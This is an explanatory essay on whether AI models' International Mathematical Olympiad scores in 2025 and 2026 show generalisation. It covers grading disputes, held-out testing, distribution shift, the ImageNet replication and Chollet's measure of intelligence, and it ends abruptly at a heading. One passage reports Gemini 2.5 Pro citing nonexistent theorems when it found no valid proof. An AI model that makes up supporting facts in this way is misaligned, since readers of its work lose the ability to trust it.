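# Does solving Math Olympiad problems count as generalisation? What benchmark success shows about learned systems

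## Olympiad problems and the scores AI systems have reached on them

AI systems now score at or near full marks on new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Some observers count this as generalisation, meaning success on cases that differ from those in training, because the problems are new and require many different methods. Others attribute it to heavy training on a familiar type of problem.

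Several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, and mathematicians' reactions were mixed from the start. Few had expected the result so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), but Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, not open questions. People who train for contests also disagree about the results. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports that some dismiss them because setters design the problems for techniques that a keen high-school student would know. Bradford, a high-school student in New York, thinks this is wrong. In his experience, AI solutions often take routes nobody anticipated, some circuitous and a few very good.

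### The contest

The IMO takes place every July in a different country, and a host organisation runs it under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025). The 2026 contest in Shanghai drew 666 contestants in 117 teams, a record according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the US team. Each contestant works alone on six problems, three a day over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Graders award up to seven points per problem, for a maximum of 42, and give all seven only for a complete proof. A contestant loses one point for a tiny slip they could repair and two for a small gap that isn't central to the argument. Substantial progress without a solution usually earns only one or two points.

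The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. They require no calculus or university mathematics, and most take only a few lines to state. In Problem 6 of 2025, for instance, contestants place rectangular tiles without overlap on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares. They must find the smallest number of tiles that leaves exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. The answer is 2112, but contestants must also show an arrangement with 2112 tiles and prove that fewer cannot work.

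The first problem of each day is normally the easiest and the third the hardest. Even strong contestants struggle with the harder ones. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that all six members of the United States team, which finished second, got full marks on problems 1 and 4. Two of the six scored zero on problem 2, and only two got full marks on problem 3.

Participating countries propose the problems. A committee in the host country reduces the proposals to a shortlist, and the Jury, which consists of the team leaders, votes on the final six shortly before the contest. Both bodies discard a proposal when somebody recognises it from an earlier contest or a book. This screening removes known problems, but it could hardly exclude known methods, since the Jury needs problems that a school student can solve in about an hour and a half. Both sides of the debate over generalisation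 can therefore cite this procedure, because it produces new problems of a familiar kind.

### Answers, proofs and how models train on them

Some other contests require only an answer. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it. The USAMO and the IMO require proofs, which somebody has to read. A correct number is weaker evidence than a correct proof because, as Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues warn in *MathArena* (2025), a model can reach the number by pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration. A benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, but they keep adding problems to theirs, also called MathArena, from contests that have just taken place.

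The distinction also matters for training. The systems with the high scores are mostly reasoning models, language models that write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers train them in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as the sources of such text. Past contest problems are widely available online, and developers often train on them, as Balunovic and colleagues note.

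The second stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. The model attempts each problem many times, and a checker rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. In one common scheme, a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so if four of sixteen attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then makes each step of the successful attempts more probable, with a weight of 0.75 (their score minus the average), and each step of the failed attempts less probable, with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to show the model a solution. Over many thousands of problems, the model comes to use methods that tend to produce correct answers more often, such as trying small cases first or rechecking a calculation. If all sixteen attempts fail, each score equals the average and nothing changes, so in this scheme a model learns only from problems it can already solve some of the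 time.

When a contest asks only for a number, developers can compare a system's answer with the known correct one. Grading a proof takes more work. Developers can state the problem in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program verifies every step of the proof, or they can have people or another model grade a proof written in ordinary prose.

In 2025, AI models did much better on problems that required only a final answer than on problems that required a proof. In tests by Balunovic and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 95% of that year's AIME problems correctly, while the top 1% of human entrants reached 84.4%. On the 2025 IMO problems it scored 16 points out of 42, or 38%, when the bronze medal cutoff was 19. xAI's Grok 4 fell further, from 90.8% on the AIME to 5 points on the IMO, where many of its first responses gave a final answer with no explanation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro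 often cited theorems that do not exist when it found no valid proof. Part of the gap must come from difficulty, because IMO problems are much harder than AIME problems whatever form the answer takes. Grok 4's bare answers, though, look like a carryover from tasks in which only the final number counts. The same researchers had seen models put an entire proof inside the box meant for a final answer more often in earlier tests than in these.

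The 38% was also generous, because the model chose which proofs to submit. For each problem it wrote 32 proofs and judged them in a knock-out tournament, and only the winner went to two human graders, who did not know which model had written it. One grader looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that without this selection the scores would probably have fallen below 10%.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

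In 2024, Google DeepMind became the first to reach a medal standard when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, which corresponds to a silver medal. The systems were specialised, and they worked under conditions far from those of the contest. According to DeepMind's own account, quoted in Willison (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, people first translated the problems by hand into formal mathematical language. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

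A year later DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points out of 42. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, which was about placing tiles on a grid. Of the 630 human contestants, only 6 solved that problem completely and another 55 received partial credit. The models now worked under conditions close to a student's. They read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit, without internet access or tools. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a post in which OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei describes the conditions for his company's model. DeepMind had given its model a curated collection of solutions and some general hints on IMO problems, while OpenAI claimed not to have optimised its model for the IMO.

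Google and OpenAI achieved the same score, but their work was graded differently. Only Google entered officially and had its result certified by the IMO, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI used its own panel of three former Olympiad medallists, according to the newsletter The Sizzle. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the IMO had invited the company about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and he said nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

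The official status of Google's result is in dispute. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of results "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators and experts" (coordinators settle the marks at the contest). A grader at the 2025 contest objected in *IMO 2025* (2025) that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from grading through channels that all the officials have endorsed, and called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation at best. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* similarly describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. At the contest itself, coordinators work from a confidential marking scheme, hear the team leaders, and compare notes with one another to keep the marks consistent.

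The quarrel matters somewhat for the medal. The threshold for gold in 2025 was exactly 35 points, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes, so losing one point would have meant silver. The quarrel matters less for the mathematics, because both companies published their proofs, which any competent reader can check, and the two objectors complained about procedure and did not claim to have found errors.

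Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that DeepMind's gold only brought out an ability that models already had. Its author had concluded from the USAMO of March 2025, on which no model did well at first, that available models such as OpenAI's o3-mini had much of what they needed for many of the problems and required only minor improvements. The tournament in the MathArena test fits this reading. Picking the best of 32 proofs raised a score from under 10% to 38%, so good proofs were already among the attempts, though rare. However, none of the six models in that test scored any points on problem 6, and the best of them scored none on problem 2, which the DeepMind and OpenAI models solved. For problem 2, at least, the test gives little sign that the models it covered already had the ability.

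### The full marks of 2026

Several parties have claimed full marks on the July 2026 problems, based on very different kinds of grading. The news agency AFP reported claims by two Chinese companies, the electronics maker Huawei and the social-media platform Xiaohongshu, as well as an experiment by the investor Deedy Das. Anthropic published a score for Claude Opus 5 in its system card. The company behind the coding tool Cline ran its own comparison, reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026).

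| Claimed by | System | Points out of 42 | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to Jurnalul |
| Xiaohongshu | dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three AI models; human experts for one solution per problem |
| Deedy Das | Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude, according to Jurnalul |
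| Cline | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 | 42, 41, 35 | Two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements |

Huawei and Xiaohongshu have the strongest claim on paper, since only their results are said to have been officially graded. Xiaohongshu described some of the conditions: companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and could not intervene while the model worked. The IMO's closing notice (2026) congratulates the students and thanks the organisers but does not mention AI. The IMO does publish news about AI companies on the same site, such as *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (2026), in which OpenAI appears as a sponsor of the IMO Association. The closing notice dates from the day of the ceremony, perhaps before anyone had finished marking the AI solutions, so its omission proves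 little. Still, the evidence that the two scores are official comes only from the companies themselves and from press reports.

Anthropic does not claim official grading but documents its procedure more fully. Claude Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, without tools and within a limit of 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. When one attempt ran past the limit, Anthropic had the model try again with less reasoning effort. A model drafted a marking rubric for each problem, and Anthropic checked the rubrics against public reference solutions. Three models then judged each of the 24 solutions separately, and a solution counted as correct only if all three agreed that it was. All 24 passed. Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, which would be a serious weakness without a further check, but human experts also marked one solution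 per problem and gave each seven points. Anthropic had decided beforehand that they would mark the first solution in the packet, so it could not pick the best of the four. This result has the best public record of the 2026 results, although Anthropic chose the experts.

The results from Das and Cline are less reliable. Both tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, on the same six problems. Das gave it 42 points, while Cline gave it 35, deducting three points on problem 2 and four on problem 6. Nobody has explained this difference, which equals the full marks for one problem and could come from the software around the model, the number of attempts or the graders. Cline also ran several attempts per model and kept the best score on each problem, which can only raise the totals. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters that anyone can download, scored 30 points under this rule,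 just above the gold threshold of 29, at a cost of about 12 cents. Its average over all attempts may well be below the threshold. This caveat matters less for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored a perfect 42, and Cline links to other groups that found the same score with different set-ups.

The rise from 35 points in 2025 to 42 in 2026 could reflect a change in the exam as well as in the models. *IMO 2025* warns that the exam's content and difficulty vary so much from year to year that an exact comparison is essentially impossible. There are only six problems, so one that happens to suit or defeat a model can change its score by a sixth of the total marks. Human results provide a rough check. The gold threshold fell from 35 points to 29, so contestants at that level found the 2026 exam harder, while perfect scores stayed about as rare, at 5 of 630 contestants in 2025 and 7 of 666 in 2026. An easier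 exam is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, unless difficulty for students has little to do with difficulty for models.

The dates also rule out the simplest explanation of the scores, that the models had already seen the solutions. Contestants sat the 2026 paper on 15 and 16 July. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, and Anthropic published its score on 24 July, so the model first encountered those six problems in the test.

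## Generalisation as success on unseen samples

The least demanding sense of generalisation comes from statistics. A system generalises in this sense if it succeeds on new examples from the same source as its training examples.

Take a large supply of contest problems as the source, and let e(x) be 1 if a system fails on problem x and 0 if it solves it. For a system with n training problems, statisticians define three quantities:

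- training error = [e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₙ)] / n, the share of its own training problems on which the system fails
- expected error = the probability that e(x) = 1 for a problem x drawn at random from the source
- generalisation gap = expected error − training error

If a system fails on 20 of the 1,000 problems it was trained on, its training error is 2%. If it would fail on 10% of all the problems the source could supply, its expected error is 10%, and the gap between the two is 8 percentage points. A system that had only stored the 1,000 answers would have a training error of zero and an expected error near 100%. Success in the statistical sense requires a low expected error, and a small gap doesn't guarantee one. A system that guesses at random on AIME problems, which have a thousand possible answers, fails about 99.9% of the time on both training problems and new ones, so it has almost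 no gap.

Nobody can observe the expected error directly, because nobody can try every problem in the source. Developers estimate it with a held-out test, made up of items they keep out of training. If the system above fails on 44 of 400 held-out problems, the estimate is 11%, with a sampling error of about three points either way. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that nearly all evaluation in machine learning relies on this step from test error to expected error. The step is sound only if the test items come from the same source as the items the claim is about, and nobody has adjusted the system to the test items. A developer who tries a hundred versions and keeps the one with the best test score will underestimate its error.

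A new IMO paper protects very well against that kind of adjustment, since nobody can tune a model on problems that the Jury has not yet chosen. The correct proofs that Claude Opus 5 wrote in 2026, two months after its knowledge cutoff, are successes on unseen samples. In this sense, the Olympiad results are generalisation from the problems of earlier years to those of a new year. Stored solutions can't explain these proofs unless the training data already contained close copies of the new problems. It is much harder to say how low the expected error is and which source of problems it applies to.

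### How much six problems can show

A score on one IMO paper estimates a system's underlying success rate from only six problems. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval excludes any rate at which a result at least as extreme would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If a system solves all six problems, the lower end of the interval is the rate p at which p⁶ = 0.025, or about 54%. A system that solves 54% of such problems would therefore get a perfect score on about one paper in forty.

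| Result | Share solved | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 problems (OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025) | 83% | 36% to 99.6% |
| 6 of 6 problems (several systems, 2026) | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 1 of the 2 hardest positions, problems 3 and 6 (2025) | 50% | 1% to 99% |
| 2 of the 2 hardest positions (2026) | 100% | 16% to 100% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the problems are independent draws with the same chance of success. But every IMO paper mixes easy and hard problems in roughly fixed proportions, so totals should vary less from year to year than they would with random draws, and the real uncertainty about an average paper is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows. The hard problems are the most informative about a strong system, but each paper has only two of them. Epoch AI therefore discusses the 2025 results problem by problem, with difficulty ratings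 on the MOHS scale, which gives more information than the totals do.

Repeated attempts don't enlarge the sample of problems. Claude Opus 5 produced 24 correct solutions in 24 attempts, four for each of the six problems. Correct solutions to 24 independent problems would raise the lower end of the interval from 54% to 86%. The repeated attempts show that the model solves these six problems reliably, but its success rate on other problems still has to be inferred from six cases. Several systems reached 42 points in 2026, but this doesn't enlarge the sample either, because they all worked on the same exam paper.

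A perfect score also means less if many systems tried and only the best results became public. If twenty unrelated systems each had a 50% chance on every problem, the probability that at least one would solve all six is about 27%. Companies choose whether to announce their scores. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) described Huawei and Xiaohongshu as the first AI labs to achieve a perfect score and expected that others might follow, which leaves the number of weaker results unclear. Luck in single attempts can't explain the result of Claude Opus 5, which solved every problem four times out of four, but the six problems may have happened to suit it.

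Balunovic and colleagues tested models on a larger sample of 162 problems from six conventional mathematics contests and the programming platform Project Euler. On the 130 problems that came from four contests with numerical answers, GPT-5 averaged 91.3%, with a reported margin of error of 2.4 points either way. That margin is probably too narrow for a claim about new problems, because each model answered each problem four times and they counted the 520 answers as separate trials. Four answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If they always were, the effective sample would be 130 and the margin 4.9 points, which is still far narrower than six problems can give.

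They also checked how stable the scores were. Four models each wrote 100 solutions to every problem, and each model's solutions were split into groups of four to give 25 separate scores. The scores hardly varied, which is good evidence that chance in a model's attempts matters little. But the problems stayed the same, so the check doesn't measure how much the score would change with different problems. Balunovic and colleagues have kept adding to MathArena, which a Stanford database now lists with 1,734 items.

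### Which problems an IMO paper represents

Pooling contests reduces the effect of chance, but it only helps if the pooled problems resemble those the claim is about. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0% on Brown University's contest and 58.1% on Carnegie Mellon's. The contests had 30 and 40 problems, so a difference of 32 points is too large to attribute to chance. The ranking of models varied less between contests. Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 80% between the AIME, the Carnegie Mellon contest and a third one, HMMT. So a single contest can indicate fairly well which model is stronger, even when it poorly predicts how many problems that model would solve elsewhere.

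The most natural source for an IMO paper is the set of problems that similar committees would choose in other years. Success on the 2026 paper is evidence of how the system would do on the 2027 paper, if the committees' standards and tastes stay roughly the same. It is much weaker evidence about Olympiad-style problems in general, and the statistics of held-out tests do not support a claim about mathematics as a whole.

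An ordinary held-out test randomly sets aside some problems from a collection, so similar problems can end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose one in ten problems in the archive of old IMO papers has a near twin elsewhere in the archive. If most of the archive is used for training, most held-out problems that have a twin will have it in the training set, which makes the test easier. A new IMO paper reduces this problem because proposals are screened to make the paper differ from past ones. A model that depends on near twins should therefore do worse on a new paper than on a random selection of old problems, so success on the new paper is somewhat stronger evidence of generalisation.

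Balunovic and colleagues cite this vetting as one reason to test models on contests, although they also found versions of several 2025 AIME problems online. The vetting screens for known problems but not known methods, so new problems are deliberately different from earlier ones only in a narrow sense.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers call a systematic difference between training examples and test items a distribution shift. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, set out a classification of such shifts, known as the GenBench taxonomy, after reviewing 449 papers on language processing with 619 experiments. They write the joint probability of an input x and its correct output y as a product:

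p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes which outputs are correct for a given input. If neither changes between training and test, there is no shift and the test is an ordinary held-out test.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. A new IMO exam is an example, because the problems change but the standard for a valid proof does not. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. They call it a full shift when both change, as when researchers train a model on music and then study how it learns language.

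Strictly, moving from contests with numerical answers to contests with proofs was a covariate shift, because the MathArena prompts asked for a full proof and so changed the input. Without that instruction, it would have been a label shift, since the same problem would call for a different kind of answer. Hupkes and colleagues explain that researchers can often turn a label shift into a covariate shift in this way, by stating the task in the input. Grok 4's tendency to answer IMO problems with just a number is the sort of error one would expect from a label shift, but on the strict reading it was a failure to adapt to the new instruction.

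Hupkes and colleagues' taxonomy also has a category, assumed shift, for studies that claim a shift without checking it. Often nobody outside the company that trained the model could check, because the training data are not public. The Olympiad results partly share this weakness. The date of the contest guarantees that the exact problems are new, but outsiders cannot measure how far they are from the nearest training examples. Hupkes and colleagues also ask which stages of training and testing a shift falls between. A type of problem might be absent from the reinforcement learning but common in the web text used for pretraining, or the reverse.

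Language researchers became interested in these distinctions because high scores on ordinary held-out tests had misled them. In one popular task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Models could often choose correctly from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the examples tended to use negation for contradictions. The held-out items had the same quirk, so the test did not expose the shortcut. Scores fell when researchers tested the models on examples from a different dataset. Expert-checked proofs leave much less room for such shortcuts.

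### The re-made ImageNet test

A shift can have a large effect even when researchers try to avoid one. The classic demonstration is a 2019 experiment by Recht and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the main benchmark in image recognition. Developers had compared their models on the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores reflected tuning to those images.

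Recht and colleagues built a new test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select the ones containing a given object. They recorded the share of workers who selected each photograph, then chose ten photographs per category, 10,000 in all, so that these shares matched those of the original test.

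Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between the two tests into three parts:

old test error − new test error = (old test error − expected error on the old source) + (expected error on the old source − expected error on the new source) + (expected error on the new source − new test error)

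The last bracket contains only chance, which for 10,000 images amounts to about one point. The opening bracket measures tuning to the old test. If tuning had been the main cause, recent models, which had benefited from more years of it, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Across all the models, the results closely followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

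Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new one, and the models kept almost the same ranking. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from a difference between the sources of the two tests. They acknowledged that tuning could still have contributed about equally to every model's drop, which this comparison would not reveal.

They also showed that accuracy was sensitive to the choice of images. Average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original level on the photographs that workers had selected most often, but 11.8 points below it on the matched photographs. All the images came from the same pool and had correct labels, so changing the selection rule alone shifted accuracy by about 14 points.

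A year later Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had rated each photograph, so the measured shares were noisy. The Flickr pool probably contained more unclear photographs than ImageNet did, so a Flickr photograph with a measured share of 75% was more likely than an ImageNet one with the same share to be an unclear picture with a lucky rating. Matching on these shares therefore let harder images into the new test. The researchers had 40 workers rate each photograph again and found average shares of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

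The models had therefore generalised from the old photographs to newly collected ones better than the raw scores suggested. The two studies also give a reason for caution about Olympiad scores, since a team that tried hard to reproduce a test still made it harder by accident. IMO committees don't try to match the previous year's exam statistically, so comparing systems on the same exam is safer than comparing scores across years. The size of the ImageNet drop doesn't show how large a drop to expect in mathematics, though, because much of it involved photographs that people found unclear, and a well-posed Olympiad problem has a definite answer.

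### Interpolation and extrapolation

Sceptics often say that AI models are good at interpolation and bad at extrapolation, meaning that they can fill in the space between training examples but cannot go beyond it. On this view, solving an IMO problem requires no real extrapolation because the problem, though new, lies among thousands of old ones.

Geometry gives a precise way to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. A training example that is a list of d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between any two places in the region. In one dimension it is the interval from the smallest value to the largest, and in two it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting for a new point is interpolation if the point is inside the hull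 and extrapolation if it is outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that, by this definition, practically every new example in a realistic dataset requires extrapolation.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are 999 training examples, with one measurement of each. A new example falls outside their range only if it is the largest or smallest of all 1,000, which has a probability of 2 in 1,000. With 1,000 independent measurements, the probability that it stays within the range on every one is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. So about 86% of the time it falls outside at least one range, and therefore outside the hull. Many points within every range also lie outside the hull, because the hull is smaller than the box formed by the ranges.

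Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the training examples unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2) / d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples.

Photographs do not fill their space evenly, and a trained network describes them with more meaningful features than pixels, so test images could still lie inside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on three image collections, including ImageNet, using random selections of the features that a trained network computes. With 10 features, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull. With 30, still far fewer than the 512 the network used, the share was 14% for one collection and at most 1% for the other two.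 Because such networks classify images well anyway, they concluded that lying outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions a model has to extrapolate even when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples.

Others dispute how much this matters. *Over-parameterization* (2022) confirms that image classification requires extrapolation, even with 64 features, but describes its extent as limited. A point can be outside the hull and still be close to it. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the main result. He used a second network to compress the activity in a classifier's last hidden layer into the few dimensions along which it really varied. In that smaller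 space, most test examples lay inside the hull, and better models had fewer dimensions. The same prediction can therefore count as interpolation or extrapolation, depending on how a researcher chooses to describe the data. Bonnasse-Gahot still agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that membership of the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

The geometric contrast is therefore of little use for deciding what an Olympiad solution shows. It is even harder to apply to mathematics than to photographs, because the point halfway between two problems in a model's numerical representation need not correspond to any problem. Someone who calls an IMO proof interpolation probably means something less geometric, for example that the proof uses only methods that appear in the training data. This may well be true of many solutions, but testing it means comparing the methods in the proof with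 those in the training data.

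## Generalisation as handling tasks that nobody prepared for

A held-out test keeps the test items away from the system but doesn't limit what its developers know. They may have studied the contest for years, written its tricks into the software or collected a million similar exercises. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a stricter account of generalisation that considers this preparation.

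Chollet distinguishes system-centric from developer-aware generalisation. System-centric generalisation is success in situations the system has not encountered, which is what error rates in statistics measure. Developer-aware generalisation is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. It treats the developers as part of the system, so their knowledge of the test counts as information the system already had. Suppose an engineer looks at 500 photographs and writes fixed rules for sorting them. The program has never processed a photograph, but its success on those 500 does not show developer-aware generalisation, because the engineer had seen them.

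He also ranks systems by how far the new situations differ from the old ones.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Situations with no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after many similar examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A wide range of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
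| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

Where an Olympiad problem belongs in this table depends on what counts as one task. Chollet classes the success of video-game systems on unseen levels of a familiar game as local generalisation. If a new Olympiad problem is like a new level, a gold medal shows local generalisation too. But his own benchmark presents every puzzle in the same format, and he counts each puzzle as a separate task because each has its own rule. Olympiad problems could be counted as separate tasks for the same reason. Deciding which level they belong to would therefore require measuring how much the problems differ from one another, because the contest's familiar format isn't enough to decide it.

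### Buying skill with training data

Chollet argues that developers can get a high score on any task they know in advance. They can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, as the builders of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or supply more training examples. Either method can raise the score without improving the system's ability to generalise.

His example is a lookup table in which developers store many game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its move. Suppose every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and copying works within a distance of 0.01. Ten well-spaced examples then cover 20% of the line, and fifty cover all of it. The score rises from 20% to 100%, but the program still can't handle situations more than 0.01 from a stored one. If the game changes so that situations fall between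 1 and 2, it fails almost everywhere.

His practical example is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, it beat top players in a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

The argument shows that a system can be very skilled without generalising much, but not that developers achieved any particular skill that way. A lookup table is also a poor model of an Olympiad solver, because a proof copied from a similar problem usually fails until somebody adapts it, whereas a move that works in one game position often works in a similar one.

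A newer version of the argument fits mathematics better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accepts in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some way from their training examples. But this ability also gives developers a new shortcut, because they can have a model generate new tasks of a given kind, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, the model has little adapting left to do when it is tested. According to the foundation, reasoning models do well in a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Olympiad mathematics meets both conditions.

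### The formal definition

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, given what a system knew at the start, what it learned from and how much the task required it to generalise. He measures all three by the length of computer programs. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has t to work from. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and I the system before training. Then:

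- generalisation difficulty, GD = H(S | T, I) / H(S), the share of the solution still missing after the initial system and the training solution have contributed what they can
- priors, P = [H(S) − H(S | I)] / H(S), the share that the initial system already supplies
- experience, E = the relevant new information gained at each training step, added up and divided by H(S)

The contribution of a task to the system's intelligence is roughly

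value of the task × skill reached × GD / (P + E)

averaged over the ways the training might go, and then over all the tasks in question.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. System A begins with 600 of those bits and gains 300 from training, which leaves 100, so GD / (P + E) = 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. System B begins with 100 bits and also gains 300 from training, which leaves 600, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If both reach the same skill, B gets more than thirteen times as much credit because it had to work out more of the solution itself.

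The gap exists because the simplest rule that fits past cases may fail on later ones. Chollet gives an example with points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails on a new one, −0.1, whose label is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right.

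Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program. Mathematics raises a further difficulty because the formula counts information but not computing time. A short program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and stop at the first valid one. Given unlimited time, it would solve every training and test problem that has a proof in Lean, so on a literal reading of the formula, Olympiad mathematics in Lean would have almost no generalisation difficulty. Chollet mentions that time and computation could be added to the definition, and they seem indispensable for mathematics, where the difficulty is finding a proof before the exam ends.

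It is also unclear which part of an AI system the formula should apply to. Chollet treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as its product, a "skill program", so an IMO score measures the skill of the product. But a reasoning model that works on a new problem for hours is constructing a solution, much as Chollet imagined a program doing for his own puzzles. One could equally treat the trained model as the intelligent system, and the mathematics it learned in training would then count as priors instead of experience. Priors and experience are both in the formula's denominator, so extensive preparation lowers the result on either reading.

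### What the developers disclosed

OpenAI claimed that it had not optimised its 2025 model for the IMO, and Alexander Wei attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering. If this is accurate, the system was not designed around the contest, for example with a library of Olympiad methods written in by hand. But the model could still have trained on many contest problems, since a general method can be applied to a collection full of them, and OpenAI did not publish the collection it used. Outsiders also could not check the claim, because they had no access to the model's training.

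Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had prepared Gemini Deep Think for Olympiad problems. It gave the model the curated collection of solutions and the general hints, and trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The developers therefore foresaw the kind of task, so the result can't be developer-aware generalisation to a new kind of task, although the 2025 problems themselves were new to everybody involved. In its announcement, DeepMind did not say how large the collection was or how closely it resembled the 2025 problems. It wrote only that the model had "access" to the solutions, which could mean training on them or reading them during the test.

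AlphaProof, one of the two systems behind DeepMind's silver-medal result in 2024, prepared on a much larger scale and continued to do so during the contest. In the weeks beforehand, DeepMind had it prove or disprove millions of problems in Lean. During the contest, the system generated variations of each problem it was working on, attempted them, and used the successful proofs to adjust its parameters, repeating this until it found a full proof of the original. Lean checked every step, so the system needed no human solutions to learn from.

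It is hard to decide whether this last stage is generalisation or buying skill. Nobody had prepared AlphaProof for the problem, and it had to work out for itself which variations were useful. But it also filled the space around the problem with examples until it could solve it, as Chollet's lookup table requires. His definition takes the amount of practice into account and does not treat it as cheating. DeepMind's announcement does not specify how close the most useful variation came to the original problem, so the size of the final step is unknown.

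### A test built on this account

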